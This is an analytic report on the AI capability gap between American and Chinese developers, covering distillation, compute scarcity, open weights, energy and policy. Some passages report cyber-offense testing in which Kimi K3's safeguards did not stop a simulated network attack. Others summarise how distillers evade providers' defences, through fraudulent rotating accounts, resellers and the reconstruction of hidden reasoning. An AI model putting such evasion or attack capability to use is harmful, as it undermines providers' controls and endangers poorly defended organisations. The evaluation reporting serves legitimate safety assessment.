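A model six months behind is almost as good as a frontier model at easy tasks and much worse at hard ones. CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, about level with GPT-5 from August 2025, and GPT-5.5 from April 2026 at 1,260. The American frontier therefore rose by about 460 points in eight and a half months, or about 325 in six. Every 400 points on CAISI's scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so six months of progress multiplies them by roughly six and a half.

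| Chance of success for a model six months behind | Chance for a frontier model |
|---|---|
| 90% | 98% |
| 50% | 87% |
| 10% | 42% |

Many users would hardly notice the difference in the first row. GLM-5.2, which CAISI placed six months behind, correctly answered 91 per cent of the graduate-level science questions in a test, compared with 96 per cent for GPT-5.5. It also fixed nearly as many ordinary software problems as GPT-5.5, but it fell far behind on rewriting whole programs and turning known software flaws into working attacks.

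Kimi K3 was similarly limited when UK AISI and CAISI tested it on 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. It never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the best American models did so with about 20 of the flaws.

A lagging model can still be dangerous. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on the simulated company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, so this is evidence of a threat to small, poorly protected organisations rather than well-defended ones. The best American models succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts, but the testers had switched off some of the safeguards that ordinary users face.

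A low price can also make up for some of the lag by letting users try a task several times. In July, a task on the Artificial Analysis index cost an average of $0.04 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $1.80 with Claude Opus 4.8, so a user could run DeepSeek's model 45 times for the price of one attempt with Anthropic's. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a task, five independent attempts give it a 41 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, about the same as one attempt by a model six months ahead. Repeated attempts help most with software that automatic tests can check, and much less with research questions, where the user may not be able to tell which answer is right.

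## What Chinese developers take from American progress

The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk. Given that difference, a capability gap of six or seven months is surprisingly small. One reason is drafting, the advantage of following close behind a leader.

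Distillation is the best-known way Chinese developers benefit from American progress, partly because American companies can count the requests sent to their own models. Chinese developers can also adopt methods that American companies have proven, buy the same training materials after the price drops, read published research, and learn ideas from people who change jobs, and some may steal secrets.

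### How distillation works

Distillation is an ordinary technique. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, cites a 2015 paper on it by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean. Companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI offers business customers tools for it, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The dispute is about developers who distill other companies' models secretly and without permission.

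The developer sends a large number of prompts to a stronger model, called the teacher, and stores the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to reproduce them one token at a time. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces this quantity:

**Loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]**

Each p is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token. Training lowers the loss by raising these probabilities, so the student gradually becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. The developer needs only the teacher's text, not access to its parameters.

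The most useful text is often the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, because it contains the steps as well as the result. According to CNAS, a developer can also ask an American model to invent new exercises, remove errors from existing training data, or grade the student model's work. Grading matters most for complex tasks, because a simple program can check a sum, but it takes a capable model to judge whether a large program has been correctly translated into another programming language.

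Distillation saves a developer much of the computation needed for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever worked. American companies now use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. If a student model solves a hard problem only once in 1,000 attempts, a teacher model that succeeds half the time can supply a solution to learn from in about two attempts, or 500 times fewer. Once the student can solve the problem one time in ten, the teacher reduces the number of attempts only fivefold.

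In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a maths test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. The gain is large, but the small model started out weak and DeepSeek had unrestricted access to the stronger one. A model has less to gain from this kind of training when it is already nearly as good as the model it learns from.

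Coding skills seem to transfer especially well. Even when an American developer hides its model's reasoning, a customer can see the code the model writes and the tools it uses, such as commands to edit a file or run a test. A Chinese developer can test the code and keep only the examples that work.

Training a model on another model's answers doesn't transfer all of the original's abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the result depends partly on how many outputs the developer can collect and how much computing power it has for training. A White House memorandum of April 2026 claimed that models distilled without permission don't match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample.

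Test scores can't establish which skills Chinese models gain from American ones. They come closer to American models on software and science tests than on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. This could be because practical skills are easier to distil, but CNAS points out that Chinese developers may instead have put their limited resources into skills that customers pay for.

### What American companies allege

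In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to train their own. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million, mainly in multi-step coding tasks. It switched nearly half of its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning but didn't name those responsible.

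Anthropic made much larger allegations on 10 September. The figures below come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

| Company | Alleged exchanges | Period in 2026 | Alleged method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | A fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Passing customers' requests to Claude; replaying sessions to recover reasoning |
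| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Passing on requests from people using DeepSeek through other companies' tools |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | June and July | Rotating 273 accounts to collect and clean up reasoning |

Anthropic also named Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. It said Alibaba had used the answers to fine-tune three generations of its Qwen models, and had used Claude to research model design and build training systems. Anthropic's report describes two separate kinds of help, because a developer can use an American model as a research assistant without training its own models on the answers.

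The companies allegedly reached Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. In one case from the February report, a single network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, so blocking one account achieved little. Developers can also spread their requests over several cloud companies. Amazon's cloud service promises customers not to share their prompts and answers with model makers, who may therefore be unable to recognise a campaign.

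Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, estimated that the 16 million exchanges in the February report contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Split equally, each company's share would be 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used for supervised fine-tuning of its R1 model. CNAS makes the same comparison but overstates the difference as "orders of magnitude", and the split was not equal, since MiniMax had most of the exchanges. If Alibaba's exchanges were equally long, they would total 1.4 trillion to 3.8 trillion tokens, though coding sessions often repeat the same text many times.

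### What the Chinese side says and what outsiders can check

China's Commerce Ministry said that American officials' accusations of industrial-scale distillation had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress. Their denial could be true even if they had distilled American models.

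Some people in the Chinese industry talk about the practice fairly openly. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, has called on Chinese companies to end their "reliance on shortcuts". According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a former ByteDance researcher said that a shortage of chips and good training data had led some developers to distil Claude instead of building their own systems, "just to be fast". In July 2026 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. He accepted that the division was falling behind as a result, which suggests he considered the technique valuable.

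Outsiders have less evidence for Anthropic's numbers, because the company holds the account records and request logs. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies in an alert on 8 September and said they had been mining American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). The alert supports the general accusation, though it comes from a government competing with China. Anthropic also has a commercial and political interest, and argues in *2028* (2026) that stopping distillation and tightening chip controls could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months.

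Chinese models also measurably resemble American ones and sometimes introduce themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. This suggests that they were trained on American models' outputs, but a model could pick up the same habits from ordinary web pages, which contain a lot of text from American chatbots. Still, several Chinese developers have very likely distilled American models on a large scale. The evidence for the exact number of exchanges is mostly Anthropic's own statements, and even an accurate count wouldn't show how much distillation improved the Chinese models.

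### Learning without copying answers

When an American company proves that a new training method is worthwhile, that knowledge alone can save its competitors money, because they can skip some of the failed experiments. American progress can also influence what they choose to build. A person familiar with DeepSeek told AI Under Heaven that the company might be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT.

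Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that such lessons are unlikely to make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. A competitor still has to work out how the new method works and then train a model, which might take another three months while the leader keeps improving. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. They would need fewer experiments if they could simply copy proven methods.

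Chinese developers can also benefit from American progress by buying **training environments and datasets** from the suppliers that serve American developers. An environment is a simulated workplace or computer system where a model practises tasks and a program or another model checks the results. American developers pay extra for the newest ones, and suppliers often sell them more widely a few months later at a much lower price. In a ChinaTalk example, one of two identical developers waits and buys the same material for a tenth of the price. It gets the same training and can spend the savings elsewhere. Chinese developers have a particular reason to buy from these suppliers because China's own environment and dataset industry is relatively undeveloped.

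Published research helps everyone, and even a blog post that leaves out details can point to a promising technique. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese developers also make extensive use of American open-source models.

It is harder to measure how much China learns through the **movement of people**. Researchers take knowledge to new employers and talk to friends at other companies, but China doesn't depend on hiring from America. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng took both his degrees at Zhejiang University and reportedly chose to build his research team from home-grown talent, according to CEPA's *America's AI advantage depends on competition and compute*. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and a growing number stay there to work, according to 80,000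 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

**Theft** could transfer American capability most completely, because someone who stole a model's parameters could run it immediately without training a new one. American companies have invested heavily in preventing this, but CNAS notes that distillation gets around those defences because it requires only access to the model's answers. The effect of theft is unknown, since successful thieves have good reason to conceal it.

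### How many months drafting is worth

The Institute for Progress has made the most detailed estimate of what distillation contributes. ChinaTalk describes the method:

1. American developers have roughly 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones.
2. Based on how models have improved with more computing power in the past, this alone should put China about 13 months behind.
3. Evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments with R1 suggests that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months.

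80,000 Hours reports that the institute likens this benefit to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That is consistent with the 6.5-month figure if every doubling of computing power is worth the same number of months. A sixteenfold increase is four doublings, so each would be worth 3.25 months, and recovering 6.5 months would take two doublings, or four times as many chips.

The estimate isn't very sensitive to the size of the gap in computing power. If American developers had only ten times as much, the expected lag would still be nearly 11 months. It depends more heavily on what share of progress comes from computing power. The computing power used in frontier training runs grows 4.2-fold a year, so American developers would have used a sixteenth of today's amount about 23 months ago. Chinese developers wouldn't be that far behind, because they can use today's methods. A lag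 of 13 months implies that computing power accounts for a little over half of progress and better methods for the rest.

The share of progress that comes from computing power is uncertain. If it were only a third, Chinese developers would be less than eight months behind without distillation, which is close to where they are. If it were 80 per cent, they would be more than 18 months behind, and there would have to be some reason they are nearly a year closer than that. The R1 experiments are a weak guide to how much distillation contributes because they concern small student models, and a large model close to the frontier may benefit much less.

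ChinaTalk estimates what the gap would be without drafting by adding the time drafting saves to the present gap of six to seven months. For the time saved, it starts from the Institute for Progress's figure of 6.5 months but suspects the true figure is slightly higher, since Chinese developers also benefit from cheaper datasets and proven methods. The total is 13 to 14 months, which would rise to 15 or 16 with a two-month allowance for models that American companies haven't released. ChinaTalk's estimate relies on the institute's main number, so the agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation.

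Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. His estimate implies a similar proportional increase, but Hindustan Times puts the current gap at three to six months, so the increase would be smaller in absolute terms.

Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, strongly disagrees that Chinese progress depends on distillation. Beren argues that outputs from frontier models give a model's reasoning an excellent start but are far from the main cause of later progress. The disagreement is about whether each new generation of Chinese models needs outputs from a new American model. If a developer can use its own last model to start training the next, distillation may help much less in the future, even if it saved months in the past.

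The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that copying explains Chinese progress better than independent innovation does, because the best Chinese models have consistently followed American ones by a few months since early 2025. But the lag would also stay constant if computing power grew at the same rate in both countries, so this evidence doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

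A direct test of how much distillation helps would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with distilled data and once without. CNAS says outsiders lack the model and the data, and that such training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A reasonable estimate of the total benefit Chinese developers get from American progress is around half a year, but anything from a couple of months to a year seems possible.

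### What China contributes

Chinese developers have made important discoveries of their own, such as DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention. As a language model writes, it keeps a record of the earlier text in memory, and the record grows with the length of the conversation. DeepSeek's method stores a compressed version, so the same chip can handle longer conversations or more users.

According to ChinaTalk, Chinese efficiency methods also reach American developers, but American innovations far outnumber them. China may therefore develop original methods and still be learning more than it contributes. Companies with closed models disclose little about their designs, so it is hard to establish what they have adopted. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* finds no strong evidence in DeepSeek's models or Kimi K2 that China uses computing power more efficiently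 overall.

Chinese influence is easier to see in open-weight models. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Jin and colleagues found that American developers initially took up Chinese open models about as quickly as Chinese developers did. American researchers, including some at companies, also use these models. American patents almost never mention them, although companies may have legal or political reasons to leave them out.

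This helps American businesses and researchers, but it gives frontier developers much less to learn from. A weaker model can still use a clever method or do a job cheaply, but it can rarely solve problems that the strongest models can't.

### Why Chinese chips wouldn't end the dependence

Domestic chips can't replace what Chinese developers learn from American models. If DeepSeek trained entirely on Huawei's chips, it could still want Claude's answers as training data. Training on another model's answers, called distillation, also reduces the computing Chinese chips have to do, because the American company's hardware generates the answers.

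More chips could make up for some of the loss. The Institute for Progress estimates that China would need four times its current computing power to offset the end of distillation, and more than that if American developers kept adding chips. Chinese companies would also have to build more of their own environments and datasets. ByteDance can wait while it builds them because it has income from other businesses, but waiting would be harder for a startup that depends on its next model.

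Zhang Yiming told ByteDance's staff that distillation could help close the gap but would make it hard to overtake the leaders. Liang had voiced a similar worry in 2024, saying that without more originality China would "forever be a follower". Their concern fits the most ambitious meaning of self-reliance, which is world leadership.

American companies have already restricted part of what distillers want. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic charges for suspicious requests even when Claude refuses to answer. Anthropic says its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. A 90 per cent cut in Alibaba's alleged campaign would still leave 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as the combined total for all three companies in the February report. OpenAI says its testers now recover hidden reasoning in less than 1 per cent of attempts,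 down from 54 per cent. DeepSeek is reportedly having trouble with hidden reasoning.

Developers can get around these defences. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some sell their customers' prompts and answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Models trained on these reconstructions improved greatly.

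If American companies withheld new models, distillation of those models would largely stop, except where Chinese developers gained access through insiders or trusted customers. Chinese developers could still train on answers they had already collected. They could also distil one another's models, so a skill one company had learned from Claude would remain available to the rest. Cheap environments, published papers and job moves would continue to spread American methods, although outsiders would find it harder to tell which methods had produced a model they couldn't use. Theft would remain possible and might become more attractive.

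The effect would take time to appear. If Chinese models continued to improve at half the American rate, the gap would take 13 months to grow by the 6.5 months that the Institute for Progress attributes to distillation.

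## How scarce computing power shapes Chinese choices

At a summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026, the moderator asked researchers from China's leading AI companies how likely the world's most advanced AI company was to be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said 20 per cent and called that "already very optimistic", according to the translated transcript in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

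Lin said American computing power might be ten to a hundred times China's. ChinaTalk later estimated that it was 16 times, near the bottom of that range. Lin added that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of their compute into research on next-generation models, while Alibaba's team used the vast majority of its own just to deliver what it had promised.

Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, thought the probability was "quite high" because Chinese companies quickly reproduce and improve on discoveries. But he named chip production, especially lithography, and software as the main bottlenecks. He also said American businesses are more willing to pay for AI, which drives many Chinese teams to look for customers abroad. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, gave no estimate. He warned that the gap might still be widening, since American companies keep most of their models closed.

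Press reports made the speakers sound more united than they were. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) attributed odds of "less than 20%" to the researchers as a group, but in the transcript only Lin gives that number. An analyst cited in Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) suggested that the speakers were using their remarks to lobby Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's H200.

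DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng made the same complaint to investors in private. "The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," he said, according to meeting minutes quoted in Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Liang was raising money, so he too had a reason to stress the shortage. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, had less to gain from stressing it. He told analysts in November that the new American rule on remote access would delay the company's next Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," he said (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*).

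### Chinese and American spending

Chinese companies are spending far more than before. Tencent's capital expenditure, which covers long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, reached 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion) in the third quarter of 2026. That was more than the 79 billion yuan it spent in all of 2025, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*. Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion), up 60 per cent in a year.

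American companies still spend much more than Chinese ones. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) estimates that US firms spent $490 billion on AI in 2025, or about $122 billion a quarter. That is six times what Tencent and Alibaba together spent in the third quarter of 2026. The comparison is rough because the Chinese figure covers only two companies, comes from a later year, and includes some spending unrelated to AI.

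Tencent and Google each put roughly 40 per cent of their quarterly revenue into AI infrastructure, and each spent more cash than it took in. But Google's revenue is much larger, so the same share buys far more infrastructure.

Independent developers have less to spend than large technology companies. DeepSeek completed its first outside funding round in May 2026, raising 50 billion yuan, 40 per cent of it from its founder, Liang Wenfeng, according to The Low Down (2026). The round raised about as much as Alibaba's capital expenditure in a single quarter.

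### Dividing chips between users and research

An AI company needs computing power to run its models for users, test new ideas and train its next model. When it can't get more chips, using more computing power for one of these leaves less for the others. The table shows a made-up company that always serves its users first.

| Situation | Total chips | Chips serving users | Chips left for research and training |
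|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Use grows by half | 100,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Use grows by half and the company adds 20,000 chips | 120,000 | 90,000 | 30,000 |
| The company also cuts the computing for each answer by a third | 120,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

In the second row, usage grows by 50 per cent, but the chips left for research fall by 75 per cent. A training run that takes 100 days on 40,000 chips would take about 400 days on the remaining 10,000, even if the company stopped all its experiments.

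The effect is stronger for a company that already uses most of its chips to serve customers. If a fraction *s* of the chips serves customers, each 1 per cent of growth in use reduces the chips left for other work by *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) per cent. The reduction is 1.5 per cent when the share is 60 per cent, and 4 per cent when it is 80 per cent. Lin's "vast majority" suggests that Alibaba's share was nearer 80 per cent, so growth in use could quickly have reduced the chips available for its research.

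One response to scarce compute is to restrict service. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it acknowledged that a shortage of high-end compute was limiting the larger version, V4-Pro (Gizchina, 2026). Restricting service leaves more compute for research but reduces revenue and the number of users.

Another response is to run smaller experiments. Lin said Alibaba's researchers didn't have the computing power to test every idea on a model with 7 billion parameters, so they used one with 1.8 billion. Training the smaller model on the same text takes about a quarter of the computation. But an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

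Companies can also use domestic chips for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training. Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said the company could run inference on a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips. He therefore expected the new American rule to have no effect on its cloud business. Lau's warning about Hunyuan was about training, so it is consistent with Mitchell's statement.

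Weaker chips can make the service worse, though. In a 2026 article from the Chinese Academy of Engineering, an expert named Zheng compares American models' tokens to "sports cars" and Chinese models' tokens to "buses", meaning that American systems tend to answer faster and more smoothly. He attributes the difference to hardware rather than software.

Alibaba hopes to escape the trade-off with chips from its own design unit, T-Head. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, says these chips can already support the training of "ultra-large-scale" models. Alibaba has filed to list T-Head on the stock market, so it has an interest in presenting the chips favourably. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), which draws on what visitors heard at a Shanghai AI conference in July, reports that frontier training in the industry as a whole still relied largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class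 chips, which Chinese developers reached through partners abroad.

Even if T-Head's chips are good enough, Wu does not expect production to increase substantially until 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, he thinks growth in Alibaba's cloud revenue could slow to between 30 and 45 per cent. Alibaba's AI and cloud revenue grew by 53 per cent in the third quarter of 2026.

### Getting more from each chip

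Scarcity gives developers a reason to look for methods that need less computing. Fortune (2026) argues that export controls pushed Chinese companies to make their models more efficient, which let them cut prices. Lin similarly said at the January summit that companies with plenty of chips have little incentive to design their algorithms and computing systems together.

Jin and colleagues found that a larger share of Chinese research focused on compressing models and running them more cheaply after the United States introduced export controls in 2022. The timing fits the argument that scarcity encourages efficiency, but demand for cheap inference was also growing, so the controls may not have caused the change.

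One common way to save computing power is the mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of a model for each token. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. If a model of that size activated one parameter in twenty, it would need 160 billion operations per token instead of 3.2 trillion. The saving is smaller when comparing models of equal quality, because a model that used all 1.6 trillion parameters for every token would probably be more capable.

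Sparse activation also does little to reduce the need for high-bandwidth memory, which is Huawei's and China's worst shortage. The chips have to store every parameter, because the model may need any of them for the next token. At eight bits each, 1.6 trillion parameters take up 1,600 gigabytes, which would require 17 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips if each has 96 gigabytes.

Storing a model's parameters at lower numerical precision, in four bits instead of eight, halves the memory they need and doubles the Ascend 950DT's peak speed from 1 to 2 petaflops. That doubling is the most the chip can gain, since real programs spend some of their time moving data. Four bits can also represent only 16 values, compared with 256 for eight bits, so each number is less exact. Developers can test whether a finished model still gives good answers after this rounding, but during training, errors can build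 up over many thousands of steps, which makes very low precision harder to use.

Attention methods that use less computation help most with long texts. Attention is how a model relates each token to earlier ones. Standard attention compares every new token with all the previous tokens, so a text ten times as long requires about a hundred times as many comparisons. Linear attention instead keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier tokens, so computation grows only in proportion to the text's length.

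Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's chief executive, said at the summit that the company's Kimi Linear design ran 6 to 10 times as fast as standard attention and performed better on long tasks. He also said a training method called Muon had doubled the company's token efficiency, so a model learns as much from half the text, which would cut the computing needed for a training run by about half. Both results come from Moonshot.

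Better software can get more out of the same chips without changing the model. Jin and colleagues report that vLLM, an open-source program for running models, handles two to four times as many requests as earlier programs with a similar delay. It uses memory more economically, so a chip can serve more conversations at once.

Data centres can also share their idle chips, which is the purpose of the planned national computing network. In a hypothetical case, if pooling kept chips busy 60 per cent of the time instead of 30, they would do twice as much work. The government aims to make full use of existing hardware but has not yet demonstrated a saving. Pooling suits inference and small experiments best, because scattered sites lack the fast links that a large training run needs.

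All these methods reduce the computing needed for a task, but they do much less to reduce the American lead. American developers can use the same techniques, and vLLM is available to anyone. If developers in both countries halved the computing needed to train a model, the Americans would still have 16 times as much computing power. Chinese companies gain an advantage only from methods that their competitors don't have or choose not to use.

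Adapting to scarce chips also takes time. Chinese journalists quoted in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* attribute the model's late release partly to moving DeepSeek's training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. DeepSeek didn't disclose which chips it finally used for training. Graylin and colleagues describe scarcity as a "managed condition" for Chinese developers, whose engineers spend part of their time adapting models to domestic chips.

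### Why companies publish their weights

Running a popular model for millions of users takes many chips. A company that publishes its model's weights can reach users without supplying all of those chips, because anyone who downloads the model runs it on their own hardware. This makes open weights particularly attractive to a developer with little compute.

Outside developers can also improve the model. Jin and colleagues compared official releases with versions that others had adapted, and found that the best adaptations repeatedly matched or beat the originals. The advantage was larger for small models than for large ones. Open release is therefore a better way to get useful small models than to reach the frontier.

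Some of the benefits surprise the developer. Lin said Alibaba released its 1.8-billion-parameter model after a junior colleague pointed out that many students couldn't afford experiments with a larger one. Phone manufacturers then asked for a model between the two sizes. A by-product of Alibaba's compute shortage thus brought the company users and ideas for new products.

Reputation matters too, especially to a company with little revenue. According to Graylin and colleagues, DeepSeek has no conventional business model, and its valuation rests on its standing as a national champion and the expectation of state support. Tang was more sceptical about what openness achieves, saying that Chinese developers were working in open source partly to make themselves feel good and that the gap hadn't narrowed as they imagined.

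American restrictions may make open models more popular. Jin and colleagues found that weekly "forks" (personal copies of a project's code) rose around major American policy announcements, by 0.143 per Chinese language-model project and 0.012 per American one. The Chinese increase amounts to only one extra copy per project every seven weeks.

Publishing a model's weights also costs its developer revenue, since other companies can run the model and compete for customers. The loss was small while few people would have paid for the model anyway. Graylin and colleagues say that chatbots earn little in China, but that foreign customers provide a growing share of Chinese developers' income. As those sales grow, a company gives up more revenue by publishing its best model's weights.

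Alibaba already keeps some of its models closed. Leaders of Chinese AI companies told Graylin that keeping models closed was a business decision, and that the government had not pressed them to stop publishing weights. Martin Chorzempa notes in DigiChina's forum that the five-year plan leaves this choice to companies. That could change. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that officials were considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models.

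### Staying close and spreading AI widely

A country with few advanced chips can try to gain more from using AI than from inventing it. This is the reasoning behind a fast-follower strategy, in which developers stay close behind the frontier while companies and public services adopt existing models. AI Plus is China's official programme for that adoption.

Di Dongsheng, a political economist at Renmin University, defended this approach in a September 2025 essay that appears in English as *China's AI Strategy*. He compares American developers to Daoists seeking immortality, because they hope for a sudden breakthrough to superhuman AI. He sees China as more like a skilled craftsman who keeps improving tools for mines, ports, hospitals and factories. He expects the American investment boom to collapse when the breakthrough fails to arrive.

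Di also wants China to win over developing countries with open models and low prices, "even at a loss if necessary". Open weights make this more practical for a country short of chips, because foreign users can run the models on their own hardware. If Chinese companies ran the models for those users, they would have to use chips they also need for research.

Huang Ping, a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, argues in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question* that the United States is better at creating new things (going "from 0 to 1") and China is better at improving them and bringing them to market ("from 1 to 10"). He therefore thinks China should aim for rough parity, keep up in the most urgent areas and use government demand to encourage companies to develop applications.

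Huang's argument partly conflicts with the self-reliance strategy. He warns against "technological nationalism" and the pursuit of full autonomy, because a country that makes its money from applications needs open markets. The government has adopted his emphasis on applications while spending heavily to replace foreign suppliers.

Some Chinese business leaders talk in terms similar to Di and Huang's. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said that Americans pursue AGI by asking what a human is, while China concentrates on practical uses such as safer cities and unmanned mining, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei boss Ren Zhengfei's Latest Remarks*. Huawei sells equipment for such projects.

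Critics doubt that China has avoided the problems Di sees in America. Rebecca Arcesati writes in her introduction to the English version of his essay that China may have an AI bubble of its own, and that Xi Jinping's belief in AI as a cure for the country's problems is "no less messianic". Di claims that Chinese companies focus on profit from the start, but investors seem unconvinced. Shares in MiniMax and Zhipu had fallen to about a tenth of their peak by November 2026, according to City News Service.

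Yao said Chinese research teams do very well with few chips once someone has shown that an idea works, but that too few of them take risks on unproven ideas such as long-term memory. A fast follower depends on others to show that new ideas work. Scarce compute reinforces this caution, since a company that can run only a few large experiments will prefer the ones most likely to succeed.

Even a follower has to add chips at the same rate as the leader to stay the same distance behind. China has about a sixteenth of American computing power, so rough parity depends on either many more chips or continued help from American progress.

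### How far electricity can replace better chips

Electricity is the one major input China has plenty of. Jeremy Wallace, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins University, reports in DigiChina's forum that the country added 315 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, up from 55 gigawatts in 2021. It added about 950 gigawatts over those five years, and its factories can now make 1,000 gigawatts of panels a year. JPMorganChase describes China's energy advantage as expanding.

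Solar panels produce their full output only in strong sunlight, but if the panels China added in 2025 average 15 per cent of their capacity, they supply about 47 gigawatts. Huawei's entire chip output for 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, would draw about 2.6 gigawatts, even at a generous three kilowatts per H100 equivalent, including cooling. Data centres also need power at night, so they can't rely on solar panels alone, but China has far more electricity than its own chips can use.

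China has plentiful electricity, so it can tolerate the heavy energy use of Huawei's systems. That energy use would be a serious handicap where electricity is expensive or the grid has no spare capacity. Chinese operators can pay for the extra electricity or get a subsidy. They can also keep old chips running for longer after more efficient ones appear.

But electricity can't make up for missing chips. More power doesn't make a weaker chip much faster, so a company has to buy several to match a better one, and each needs its own memory. China's factories can't yet make enough chips or memory. Graylin also notes that linking many weaker chips is a workable way to speed up training but does much less to reduce the cost of inference.

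Alibaba wants more than 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity worldwide by 2032, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. At three kilowatts per H100 equivalent, filling 20 gigawatts with AI chips would take about 6.7 million H100 equivalents, or more than seven years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate. In *Alibaba bets on T-Head chips as US closes remote AI compute loophole*, Fong expects the chip shortage to slow the plan.

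China's surplus of power would become more valuable if its chip output grew quickly. Epoch AI thinks Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030. At three kilowatts each, that year's chips would need 36 to 54 gigawatts, well within the 280 gigawatts of data centre capacity that Goujon and colleagues expect China to be able to power by then. American companies might then have chips they lack the electricity to run, while their Chinese competitors could use theirs as soon as they arrived.

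## Caution in Chinese AI policy

A Chinese developer with enough chips and electricity still needs official permission to offer a new model to the public. Officials are cautious about AI for three reasons. They fear losing political and social control, so they regulate what a model may say and who may use it. They also worry about accidents and AI that humans can no longer control, but so far they have responded mostly with guidance, research and voluntary tests. Finally, their concern about wasted investment affects which projects local governments build.

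According to a note in CSET's translation of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard, the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An official who calls for safer AI may therefore be thinking of censorship, hackers or AI systems that escape human control.

### How a model gets permission to launch

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, oversees the launch of public AI services. It set up a registration system for recommendation algorithms in 2022 and later adapted it for generative AI, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025).

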